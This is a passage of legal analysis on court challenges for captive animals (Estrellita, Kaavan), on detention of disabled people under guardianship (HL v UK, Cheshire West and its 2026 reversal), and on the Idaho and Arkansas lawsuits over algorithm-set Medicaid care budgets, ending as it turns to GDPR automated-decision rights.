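Two years later, Ecuador's Constitutional Court addressed the predator problem and the gap between species and individual in a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita. Taken from the forest as an infant, she lived for about 18 years in the home of Ana Beatriz Burbano Proaño, a librarian in Ambato who regarded herself as the monkey's mother. Ecuadorian law forbids keeping wild animals as pets. According to *El uso del hábeas corpus en la protección de los animales*, environmental officials seized Estrellita in 2019 and took her to a zoo. She died about a month later, on 9 October.

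When Burbano petitioned for habeas corpus that December, she wanted Estrellita back and a licence to keep her. According to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador, she learned only while the case was under way that Estrellita had already died. She did at least find out through the petition what had happened to Estrellita, while the petitions for Tommy in New York never established what had happened to him.

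A judge in Baños rejected the petition in February 2020, holding that the authorities' recovery of Estrellita had not been illegal, illegitimate or arbitrary. The provincial court upheld the decision. According to the Constitutional Court of Ecuador (2021), the provincial court reasoned that a claim to liberty did not fit a wild animal, and that Burbano could have kept in constant contact anyway because the zoo was open to the public. The provincial judges added that the case needlessly burdened the courts because it concerned "un ser inerte", an inert being.

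They may have meant only that Estrellita was dead, but their remark about visiting shows that they had Burbano's interests in mind rather than Estrellita's. Visiting the zoo might have consoled Burbano, but it would not have addressed whether Estrellita should have been there.

Burbano's position was unusual among these cases because she was asking a court to return the captive to her own house. Gómez had no claim to own Chucho, and the American organisations wanted the animals to go to sanctuaries. Burbano knew Estrellita far better than anybody at the zoo or the ministry did, and she was also a former custodian who wanted custody again. The American federal test for a next friend would probably have allowed her to sue on Estrellita's behalf, but it would not have helped the judge decide whether her home was the right place for a monkey.

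### From nature's rights to Estrellita's

Estrellita's case reached Ecuador's Constitutional Court on 30 June 2020. The court can select finished habeas cases for review to set binding precedent, so it could still review this one after she died. In the United States, a habeas case usually ends when the captive dies, because a judge can no longer order release.

Article 71 of Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature, or Pacha Mama, the right to have its existence and life cycles respected, and anyone may ask the authorities to enforce that right. The constitution does not settle the legal status of individual animals. In *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22*, issued on 27 January 2022, Judge Teresa Nuques Martínez of the Constitutional Court reasoned that nature includes individual animals as well as ecosystems and species. The rights of nature can therefore protect one wild animal, even if losing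 that animal would not endanger the species. Defaz Andrango (2026) describes this as an evolving interpretation of article 71 that made captive wild animals subjects of rights.

Nuques used two principles to determine those rights. First, they depend on the species, so only an animal that migrates can have a right to its migration routes. Second, they must respect the relationships between species, so a predator that kills its prey does not violate the prey's right to life. This answers Ortiz's objection well. The problem Ortiz raised arises if an animal's right to life works exactly like a human's, and Nuques had no reason to assume that, because she derived the right from an ecosystem in which animals eat one another.

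The step from nature to the individual is harder to defend. A right that belongs to a whole does not automatically belong to each of its parts. A company can sue over a broken contract, but that does not entitle each employee to sue. Conservationists sometimes kill individual animals of an invasive species to save an ecosystem, and the rights of nature would seem to support the killing. Estrellita had lived in a house for almost all her life and contributed nothing to any forest, so to explain why people wronged her, the judges needed the idea that a sentient animal matters for her own sake. That idea is plausible, but the argument depends on it more than on article 71. Serra-Palao (2025), in *Naturaleza, animales, derechos*, examines where the court's two lines of thought agree and where they diverge.

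Because of Article 71, the judges could rely on the text of the constitution without stretching the meaning of "person". They also did not need to decide whether Burbano was a suitable representative, because anyone may invoke the rights of nature.

The court found fault with both custodians. It held that taking Estrellita from the forest and keeping her in a human home had violated her rights, and that the authorities had also violated them by putting her in a zoo without first examining her condition and circumstances. A monkey who has spent 18 years with people may not cope with a sudden separation, and officials who wanted to protect wildlife should have considered that before they moved her. It is less certain that the move killed her, since her death soon afterward does not by itself prove the cause.

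If Estrellita had been alive, the judge would still have had to choose between custodians after making these findings, as Mansfield did with Anne Bissell. Burbano had no right to keep her, the zoo was a poor choice, and she could hardly have gone back to the forest alone. Her old home might have been the least harmful place for her, even though her captivity there began unlawfully.

### Rules for the next animal

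The judges could no longer help Estrellita, so they made orders for other animals. They told the environment ministry to write rules for its dealings with wild animals, especially those it seizes. They also ordered the Ombudsman, the public official who defends citizens' rights, to draft a law on animal rights for the National Assembly to debate. The Ombudsman prepared a bill, and Segovia Cisneros (2022) proposed changes to it that September in *Análisis de la sentencia NO. 253-20-jh/22 (caso Mona Estrellita)*, which also discusses a dissent from the judgment.

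The litigation continued for almost five years after Estrellita's death. In July 2020 Burbano brought another constitutional action. In *Sentencia 810-20-EP/24* (2024), the Constitutional Court of Ecuador rejected an action, apparently Burbano's, against the two habeas rulings because its 2022 judgment had already reviewed both.

Such a ruling could do more good than an order for one monkey, since officials seize many wild animals and the ministry's rules apply to all of them. But it gives the authorities no reason to hurry in any one case. Guerrero had complained that 36 hours was too short to judge a bear's welfare, while Estrellita was dead in about a month. Letting judges act in two stages would reduce both problems. A judge could first issue a quick order against moving the animal, like the one for Tommy, with an exception for danger and a duty to report on its health. A hearing on its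 permanent home could follow once experts had seen the animal. The Manizales tribunal had noted that Colombia's collective action already allows interim measures, so this would not be a radical change there.

In Ecuador, even the quick stage would have required someone to go to court within days of the seizure, but Burbano waited nearly three months. Officials who take an animal from a private home could prevent this at very little cost by having a vet examine it first and telling the former keeper where it is.

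### Kaavan's transfer

The claimant in Pakistan used a different kind of writ, which allows a High Court to order a public body to do what the law requires of it. In 2019 the Islamabad Wildlife Management Board, the capital's public conservation body, filed a writ petition against the city government over Kaavan, an elephant at Islamabad's Marghazar Zoo. Kaavan had come from Sri Lanka as a calf in 1985 and had lived alone since his companion died in 2012. The city ran the zoo and was therefore responsible for its animals' welfare, as Sohrt explains in *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Versus Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad*.

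This avoided most of the problems that had defeated Chucho's case. The board had to show that officials were failing in a duty, not that Kaavan was a person or that "liberty" was the right word for what he lacked. The court could also choose a remedy that suited an elephant. Related petitions before the same judge concerned a bear at the zoo and the killing of stray dogs in the city.

Chief Justice Athar Minallah of the Islamabad High Court decided *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Versus Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad* on 21 May 2020. He opened the judgment with a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that a good deed done to an animal is "as meritorious" as one done to a human. His legal sources included Pakistan's 1890 animal cruelty act and the constitutional right to life. That right belongs to humans, but he reasoned that human life depends on the welfare of other species. Minallah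 later argued publicly for the Honolulu elephants.

Minallah also held that animals have legal rights. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Pakistan Court Case* quotes his finding that Kaavan had endured three decades of "unnecessary pain and suffering". He surveyed rulings from other countries and found a consensus that an animal is not merely a thing. That is a fair reading, since even Judge Fahey in New York had said this about chimpanzees, but there was no consensus that animals have rights a court can enforce. Colombia's Constitutional Court had denied Chucho habeas corpus only four months earlier.

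Minallah ordered Kaavan's transfer from Marghazar Zoo to a suitable sanctuary and the removal of the zoo's other animals. He barred the government from bringing in new ones until it had redesigned the zoo to international standards. The remedy probably did not depend on the declaration of rights. If the city had a duty to prevent Kaavan's suffering and could not do so at the zoo, the court could order it to send him somewhere better.

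Kaavan had spent 35 years at Marghazar, but the remedy came in time for him. He flew to a sanctuary in Cambodia at the end of November 2020, about six months after the judgment. The court was still supervising the case. An order of 27 November, in the Islamabad High Court's *Islamabad Wildlife Management Board Vs Metropolitan Corporation Islamabad* (2020), records that the board's chairman attended with a team from Four Paws, the international animal charity that organised the journey.

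Other claimants would find this hard to copy because both sides were public bodies and the claimant was an official wildlife agency that wanted the animal moved. A private owner, such as Tommy's, does not have a city's public duties, and a public agency that approves of an animal's captivity will not sue to end it. In Chucho's case, the environmental authorities had chosen the zoo.

Despite the court's order, two of the zoo's lions died during their transfer in July 2020, after workers lit fires in their enclosure to drive them into crates.

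## Human wards against guardians and hospitals: HL v. United Kingdom and after

Most of the animal cases failed because judges would not accept that the captive could hold a right to liberty. In 1997, lawyers for HL, an autistic man who could not speak, sought habeas corpus against an English hospital. Nobody doubted that he was a legal person who could hold that right, but he still lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Six years after that ruling, the European Court of Human Rights found that the hospital had detained him and that habeas corpus had not given him an adequate way to challenge his detention.

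### An informal patient

HL was born in 1949 and spent more than 30 years in Bournewood Hospital. In 1994 the hospital discharged him on a trial basis to paid carers, Mr and Mrs E, and he lived with them for three years. On 22 July 1997, at a day centre, he began hitting his head with his fists and banging it against a wall. Staff could not reach his carers, so a local doctor sedated him and he went back to Bournewood, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004).

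HL's psychiatrist, Dr M, considered committing him under the Mental Health Act 1983, which set criteria for detention and let patients ask a tribunal to review it. She decided committing him was unnecessary because he was "quite compliant" and had not tried to run away, though she later swore she would have detained him if he had resisted. HL therefore became an informal patient, a category that covered both people who had agreed to come in and people who could not agree but did not object.

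Dr M discouraged HL's carers from visiting, partly because HL might think he could go home with them afterwards. They accepted this for a few days, then began asking to see him. In September the staff recommended a weekly visit, but by then the carers were taking legal advice, and they did not see him until 2 November. Keeping them away also affected the evidence, because HL could not say that he wanted to leave and the people who knew him best were not there to notice if he showed it in some other way.

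### From the High Court to the House of Lords

Around September 1997, a cousin acting as HL's next friend applied for habeas corpus, judicial review of the admission, and damages for false imprisonment. The High Court refused, holding that an informal patient was not detained.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Woolf held that people are detained if whoever controls the premises intends to stop them leaving and can do so. Mr and Mrs E wanted HL back and the hospital would not let him go, so Woolf found that he was detained. It did not trouble Woolf that HL would be leaving for other carers, although New York's judges later counted a similar request against Happy. He also ruled that a hospital could detain a psychiatric patient only under the 1983 Act, whose procedures Bournewood had not used.

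The judges indicated on 29 October that HL would win, and the hospital formally detained him that same day. Formal detention gave him the right to a review under the Act. His lawyers applied to a tribunal within a week, and two psychiatrists from Cambridge reported on 27 November that he did not need to be in hospital. He was home by 5 December, before any tribunal had met, after 99 days as an informal patient and 37 as a formal one. The hospital's team said that he had settled enough to go home, so the outside report may not have been the only reason for his release.

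In June 1998 the House of Lords unanimously ruled for the hospital, but the judges held only by three to two that it had not detained HL. Lord Goff, for the majority, distinguished actual restraint from restraint that would happen only if the patient tried to leave. HL was on an unlocked ward and had never tried to leave. Lord Steyn called the suggestion that HL was free to go "a fairy tale", because staff had sedated him regularly, watched him continuously and kept his carers away.

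Steyn nevertheless agreed with the others that the common-law doctrine of necessity justified the hospital's actions. The doctrine lets people act for someone who cannot consent if a reasonable person would do the same in his best interests. Steyn regretted the result because it left doctors with "effective and unqualified control" over patients like HL. The Mental Health Act Commission, an official watchdog, had estimated that a ruling for HL would add 22,000 detained patients on any one day. Such a ruling would have meant more work for hospitals, but they were already keeping these people without a right to review.

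### Why habeas corpus was too narrow

The Strasbourg judges applied the right to liberty in article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They found that the hospital's staff had "complete and effective control" over HL's care and movements. He was under continuous supervision and not free to leave, so it did not matter much whether the ward was locked. His compliance did not settle the question either, especially since everyone accepted that he lacked the legal capacity to agree or disagree.

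The court found a breach of article 5(1), which requires a lawful procedure for taking away someone's liberty, because HL's detention lacked safeguards. No rule set out who could propose admitting a patient like him, on what medical evidence, for what purpose or for how long. Nobody had to keep checking that he still needed to be there, and he had no appointed representative. The judges accepted that the staff had acted in good faith and that his condition had justified confinement until he left. But in 2001 the assessors in an official inquiry had found it hard to see why he had not gone home by the day after his admission. The court awarded him legal costs but no damages.

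It also found a breach of article 5(4), the right to have a court review a detention. Under the court's earlier decisions, a state may confine someone for mental disorder only if three conditions hold:

1. Reliable evidence shows that the person has a mental disorder.
2. The disorder is serious enough to require confinement.
3. The disorder persists for as long as the confinement does.

These conditions concern the patient's health, but an English judge hearing a habeas petition mainly asked whether the hospital had the legal power to hold him. HL also sought judicial review, which let a judge consider the doctors' decision, but only to ask whether any reasonable decision-maker could have made it. Dr M could therefore have been wrong about HL's need for hospital care and still have won. HL's lawyers added that the English judges had relied on sworn statements without cross-examination and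 had received no independent psychiatric evidence on whether he should be detained.

The Strasbourg court had already criticised habeas corpus for this in 1981, in a case about a patient detained under a statute. In HL, the government argued that judges would look more closely at a detention under the common law, but it could not cite a case in which they had. Even if New York's judges had accepted that Happy could use the writ, her lawyers might have met the same problem, because a judge who deferred to the zoo's veterinarian would have had little left to decide.

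### What article 5(4) requires

The article itself is one sentence long, and the court's decisions have filled in much of the detail. For someone confined because of a mental disorder, it requires the following:

- The person can start the case, directly or through someone who will genuinely pursue it.
- A court, or a tribunal with similar independence, makes the decision.
- The review covers the conditions that justify the confinement, including whether the person still needs it. The judge does not have to remake every clinical decision.
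- The decision comes speedily.
- The court can order release if the confinement is unlawful.
- Further reviews are available at reasonable intervals, because a disorder that justified confinement in July may have eased by December.

HL also complained that the burden of proof had been on him. The court did not need to decide that point, but it had said in another patient's case, *Hutchison Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2003), that the authorities must prove the grounds for detention. This is fair to a patient, since the custodian holds the medical records and employs most of the witnesses.

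A right to apply for review may still be useless to a person who cannot make an application. *M.H. v. the United Kingdom* (2013) concerned a woman with a severe learning disability whom a hospital had detained for assessment. She could not apply to a tribunal herself, and the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of article 5(4) for the first weeks of her detention. It found no breach for the later period, after a minister had referred her case to the tribunal. Automatic referral would avoid the problem, but it would also use hearings on patients who are content to stay.

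### Guardians who control access to court

HL's cousin could sue on his behalf without the hospital's permission. In two later Strasbourg cases, the law gave the power to sue to the people whose decisions the ward wanted to challenge.

*Shtukaturov v. Russia* (2008) began when a St Petersburg court declared Pavel Shtukaturov legally incapable after a ten-minute hearing that nobody had told him about. His mother became his guardian, and he learned of the ruling only when he found a copy among her papers. He contacted a lawyer, and soon afterwards his mother had him admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Because she had agreed to the admission, Russian law treated it as voluntary, so no judge reviewed it. The hospital refused to let him see his lawyer, and the Russian courts would not consider his appeal because only his guardian could bring one. She was also the only person who could have gone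 to court for his release, and she wanted him in hospital. The Strasbourg judges found breaches of both parts of article 5.

In *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012), Rusi Stanev's guardian was at first a council official who had never met him. In 2002, without consulting him, she placed him in a remote care home for men with mental disorders, about 400 kilometres from his home town. The home's director later became his guardian. Stanev could visit the village and occasionally travel further, but only with the director's permission. When he tried to regain his legal capacity, the prosecutor and the mayor refused to bring the case for him, and he could not bring it himself.

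The Strasbourg court found that Stanev had been unlawfully detained in the home, that he had no way to have a judge review his detention, and that the living conditions were degrading. It also held that someone in his position must in principle be able to ask a court directly to restore his legal capacity. Bulgaria could still limit how often he applied, so this right need not lead to endless hopeless petitions.

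One ward had a mother as guardian, and the other had an official and then a manager, but both wards faced the same obstacle. Better guardians would help some wards but would not remove the conflict of interest when a ward challenges the guardian's own decision. To avoid that conflict, wards need to be able to go to court directly or through a representative whom the guardian does not choose.

### Contentment and the Cheshire West test

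Britain responded to HL's case with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which took effect in England and Wales in 2009. A care home or hospital that needs to deprive someone of liberty must apply to the local authority for authorisation. The authority arranges six assessments, including whether the detention is in the person's best interests. The person gets a representative and can challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection. The law gives "deprivation of liberty" the same meaning as in article 5, so judges' reading of that article determines who receives these protections.

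In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of a man known as P and two young women known as MIG and MEG. All three had learning disabilities and lived outside hospital. Lady Hale took her test from HL's case and held that people are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. People are not free to leave if staff would prevent a permanent move, even if they have never tried to go. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) cites her remark that a gilded cage is still a cage. The judges agreed about P but divided four to three over MIG and MEG, who seemed happy where they lived.

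Under this test, a person could be confined even if she was content. There is good reason for this rule, since people may accept a placement because they have never known another or have learned that objecting does no good. An outsider who visits and asks may discover this. But the test also required the same process for someone happily settled with a family as for someone who tried to leave every day.

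Local authorities could not keep up. Applications in England rose from 13,715 in the year before the ruling was fully in effect to 137,540 in the next. The latest figures, for the year to March 2025, are in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026):

| Measure | 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| Applications received | 364,900 |
| Applications completed | 353,935 |
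| Completed without any assessment | 178,140 |
| Still unfinished at the end of the year | 118,850 |
| Average time to completion | 126 days |
| Standard applications completed within the 21-day limit | 21.1% |

The average wait was longer than the 99 days HL spent as an informal patient. It had fallen from 144 days the year before, but a safeguard that takes four months is a poor one for a frail person in a care home. Local authorities granted 97.5 per cent of the applications that assessors fully examined. This may mean that most of the placements were suitable, or that assessors rarely saw a better alternative. An assessment can still help when the application is granted, because the assessor can get the care home to loosen its restrictions.

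### The Supreme Court reverses itself

In October 2025 the UK Supreme Court heard a case about a change that Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to make to a code of practice. The revised code would say that people without the legal capacity to choose where they live could still consent to their confinement by showing that they were content. On 2 June 2026 seven judges unanimously approved the change and overruled *Cheshire West*, according to the court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

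Lord Sales and Lady Simler wrote that the Strasbourg court had never reduced article 5 to Hale's two questions. A judge must consider the whole situation, including how long the restrictions last, how they affect the person, what they are for and how normal the home is. In a difficult case, it helps to ask how far the arrangements resemble imprisonment in a cell. People without legal capacity can still give valid consent under article 5 if they are aware of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

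Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* who now loses the protection of article 5. MIG and MEG would lose it because both were happy where they lived. MEG sometimes had outbursts and staff sometimes restrained her, but the judges did not think this outweighed the signs that she was content. People too disabled to form a wish to leave are also outside the article, because the judges reasoned that they are held back by their condition and not by anyone else.

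That last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who cannot leave alone may still have relatives who would take her home, and a custodian who refuses to let them is preventing her from leaving. Lord Woolf treated this kind of refusal as detention in HL's case. The new ruling would probably still protect HL, because he was in a psychiatric hospital, isolated from his carers and regularly sedated, and the judges said that acquiescence under sedation carries less weight. But a patient without carers like Mr and Mrs E to ask for his return would find it harder to show that he was detained.

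Hale's majority had worried that without her test nobody independent would regularly check whether a placement was suitable. Sales and Simler thought this was a poor reason to stretch the meaning of detention, and pointed out that people in care have other protections, such as external reviews and audits. They were right that a need for oversight does not make a placement a detention, but an audit does not give a resident access to a judge who can order her release. Their approach also creates a practical difficulty, because the independent check now depends partly on whether the resident is content, and her care home's staff will usually be the first to judge that.

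The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tries to reduce this risk. It warns staff that compliance is not automatically consent and tells them to watch for sedation, fear and a wish not to be a burden. Pushing staff away or trying to leave can count as an objection. Staff who are unsure should refer the case to the local authority or the Court of Protection. The advice is sensible, but it relies on staff to doubt their own impression that a resident is happy.

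Early rulings show how much now depends on the individual judge. In July 2026 Judge Owens considered a young woman in supported living who could not go out without a member of staff. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a law firm's review of the new cases, reports that Owens inferred no consent because the woman had told different people different things about where she wanted to live, and found that the placement was clearly a deprivation of liberty. Judge Burrows reached the opposite result for AR, an autistic man of 25 who was also under continuous supervision. He found that AR did not understand the arrangements well enough to consent, but that the restrictions protected him and did not amount to confinement. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports that Burrows welcomed a year's funding for an independent advocate but declined to require a further review hearing.

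The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, which had taken part in the Supreme Court case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). No one can challenge the ruling itself in Strasbourg, because it did not decide any individual's rights. Someone who loses the safeguards could presumably bring a new case there after losing in the British courts.

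### Protection, support and control

Defenders of guardianship argue that a person who cannot understand a tenancy, a treatment or a relative's plan to take his savings needs someone with the legal power to act for him, and that a court can supervise a guardian it has appointed. HL might have benefited from a guardian. Mr and Mrs E knew him well, but Lord Goff held that they had no superior claim to decide what happened to him. The Strasbourg judges contrasted his case with *Nielsen v. Denmark* (1988), in which a mother had put her son in hospital and could have taken him out whenever she liked. If Mr and Mrs E had held that kind of authority, they might have taken HL home in July.

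The case against guardianship relies on article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006). Under the article, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states must replace guardianship with supported decision-making, in which a helper explains the options and the disabled person decides. If nobody can find out what the person wants, the helper should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of deciding what is best for them.

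The argument is strongest on access to court. A guardian may need the power to stop a ward from signing away his flat, but protecting him does not require keeping him from a judge, and Shtukaturov and Stanev show the harm this can do. Abolishing guardianship is harder to defend. When HL was banging his head against a wall, someone had to act before anyone could work out his preferences. A helper who interprets the wishes of a man who cannot speak has nearly as much power over him as a guardian would, and needs as much supervision. When they ratified the treaty, Canada and Australia reserved the right to keep some substitute decision-making.

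The Supreme Court's new approach to consent resembles article 12 in giving weight to the wishes of people who lack legal capacity. Sales and Simler thought it arbitrary to disregard what everyone in that group says because some of them cannot communicate. But the approach gives more weight to agreement than to refusal. A resident who shows that she is happy may lose the right to an independent review, while one who objects usually keeps that right, but the authorities can still decide that she must stay. A supporter of article 12 would want her refusal to carry as much weight as her agreement.

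Either approach depends on somebody learning to understand the person. Bournewood's psychologists wrote a detailed "communication dictionary" to help people communicate with HL through voice, actions and routines, but they issued it on 27 November 1997, eight days before he went home. For most of his stay, the staff had judged his compliance without it.

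## Disabled people against care algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas

Disabled people who live at home depend on whoever pays their carers, and a large enough cut in funding can push them into an institution. In Idaho and Arkansas, officials used software to set how much home care people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. People whose care was reduced sued and won. The Idaho judge examined whether the formula was reliable, while the Arkansas judge decided only that the state had adopted its formula without proper public notice.

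### How Idaho calculated a budget

The Idaho programme serves adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live in the community. Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare caps its spending on each person. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor visits, talks to a guardian or relative, and fills in a form of about six pages. For toileting, for example, the options are independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software assigns a dollar amount to each answer and adds it to, or subtracts it from, a starting figure called the constant.

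For a plaintiff known as K.C., the software started with the 2011–12 constant of $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a running total of $30,167.94. Further adjustments produced her final budget.

In July 2011 the department had changed the constant, the factors and their weights, and many budgets fell. Courthouse News reported that the benchmark budget dropped from $54,965 to $24,476, which matches K.C.'s constant. The additions varied from person to person, so not everyone lost 55 per cent of their care. The plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42 per cent and complained that the department kept the formula secret.

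They sued in 2012. Judge B. Lynn Winmill restored the earlier budgets while the case continued, and later extended this protection to all of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* gives that order's value in its title, but the ACLU represented the plaintiffs and had reason to stress the amount. In a partial settlement, the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its budget methods and tools.

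### The data behind the formula

The plaintiffs' investigation of the formula found that the department had started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The department's statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total.

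The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result, which can be true if the missing records resemble the remaining ones. But the department's own analyst found that the area around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, so the losses were not random. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found.

The department's staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15 per cent of participants. Its lawyers pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", because hundreds of people could have too little even if most had enough. The department had never checked how many did, and it had not recalculated the tool each year as it knew it should. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing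 the tool during the lawsuit.

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He did not order a particular formula, because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the tool.

### An appeal against K.C.'s budget

Winmill's ruling gives K.C.'s figures and describes the appeal process that anyone with a reduced budget would have had to use, but it does not cover an appeal by K.C. herself.

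K.C. would have begun with her notice, but the 2011 notices gave the new amount without explaining why it had gone down, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015), a legal research service. A lower figure might have been right if she had needed less help with dressing that year, but wrong if the assessor had ticked the wrong box or the department had changed the weight given to dressing. She could not tell which had happened, so she would not have known what to argue.

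She would also have had trouble checking her scores. The assessor used a published test, the Scales of Independent Behavior, and copied points by hand from many pages onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A participant could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and the department did not allow the booklet at hearings. The test's publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people be coached for the test.

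The officials she met along the way had limited powers:

| Official | Power over the budget |
|---|---|
| Assessor | Described her needs, while the software set the amounts |
| Programme manager | Could raise the budget only if her "health and safety" required it |
| Care manager | Could approve a plan of services that fitted the budget |
| Hearing officer | Could uphold a decision or send it back, but not change a budget |

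Neither the legislature nor the department had defined "health and safety", so the programme manager used her own judgment. She gave no reasons when she refused an increase. K.C. could then go to a hearing, to the department's director and finally to court. About two thirds of participants could also ask for a separate "exception review".

Few participants could do all this alone. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for people in the programme, said that most of her clients could not read the notice and almost none could fill in a request for a hearing. The department expected relatives, guardians and coordinators to help, but 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. Nobody paid coordinators specifically for work on appeals. The manager answered "I'm not aware that we do anything" when a lawyer asked how the department made sure that someone without family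 or a willing volunteer could appeal.

### What Winmill ordered

Winmill treated the benefits as a form of property, which the state cannot reduce without fair procedure. To decide how much procedure was due, he used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. A judge weighs the importance of what the person may lose, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. He gave the department 90 days to submit four plans:

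1. Participants must be able to see the parts of the test they need to contest a cut, and show them to the hearing officer.
2. Before an informal review or any step to confirm a cut, every participant must have a competent person committed to helping with the appeal.
3. The department must define "health and safety" and say what evidence proves it.
4. It must improve the budget tool and test it regularly.

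He also rejected the department's latest draft notice. It had a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified", so an assessor could have relied on somebody else's comments without telling the participant what they were. He thought that showing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order could meet the publisher's concerns.

The second requirement is the most demanding and probably the most useful, because a better letter does little for someone who cannot read it. But a participant still had to persuade a hearing officer with limited power, and Winmill did not let hearing officers set budgets. He also refused to hold that every cut made for budgetary reasons would put people at serious risk of institutionalisation. Idaho could still spend less on care if its method was fair.

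A later settlement provided for the new standard, clearer notices, help with appeals and copies of the scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Carrying out the settlement was slow, so in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed it up (ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*).

### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgment

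Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each disabled person received with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In January 2016 the state merged two home-care programmes into ARChoices and began to use an algorithm instead, which sorted people into "resource utilization groups" based on an assessment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that the federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

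In an early order, a federal judge, D.P. Marshall, recorded that the department had reduced care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, among others. In January 2017 seven people sued in state court, saying the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. A cut of that size would leave someone with 40 hours of help a week with fewer than 23.

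The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017. It agreed that the plaintiffs would probably win and that the cuts threatened irreparable harm, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). It also let them sue without first completing the department's appeals process. That was sensible, because an appeal about one person's hours is a poor way to challenge a rule that applies to everyone.

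In May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm, which it had applied to about 8,000 people, until it adopted a proper rule. According to the Associated Press (2018), he did so because the department had not given adequate public notice before it began. Griffen applied a state law that lets the public learn of a proposed rule and object to it, whereas Winmill, in the Idaho case, wanted each participant to know why her own budget had fallen. A week after his order, Griffen held the department in contempt for defying it.

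A judge can fault a state's public notice without deciding whether the formula is any good, and the state can then fix the problem by announcing the same formula again. Arkansas did much the same. Disabled people told legislators that the algorithm had left them with too little help, and two committees recommended rejecting the new rules, but a legislative panel approved them. Its chairman, Kim Hammer, said this was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. One critic, who said the algorithm had cut his hours, did not want to hold up other people's services. The department hoped to start a different system the following year.

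The procedural ruling still helped the plaintiffs. They kept their hours while the case continued, and the department had to defend its algorithm to the people it affected. But the plaintiffs did not win a judgment that anyone had received too few hours, which would have been harder for the state to avoid.

### A right to a human decision in Europe

In the European Union, article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable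 safeguards, so someone contesting a decision about welfare benefits may have to look in that law for the right to a human reviewer.

The word "solely" is difficult to apply because an authority could add an employee who signs whatever the software produces. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains that the employee must have the training and authority to depart from the proposed result. By that standard, an Idaho hearing officer who could not change a budget would not make the decision a human one.

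In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank's choice depends heavily on the score. Otherwise, SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay, could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The same reasoning could cover a contractor whose software calculates care hours that a local authority then adopts.

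In February 2025 the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision, and the court held that the company must explain, in terms the person can follow, which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. For K.C., that could mean telling her what her budget would have been if the assessor had entered "total support" for toileting. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, much as Winmill did with the publisher's test.

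### When Article 86 applies

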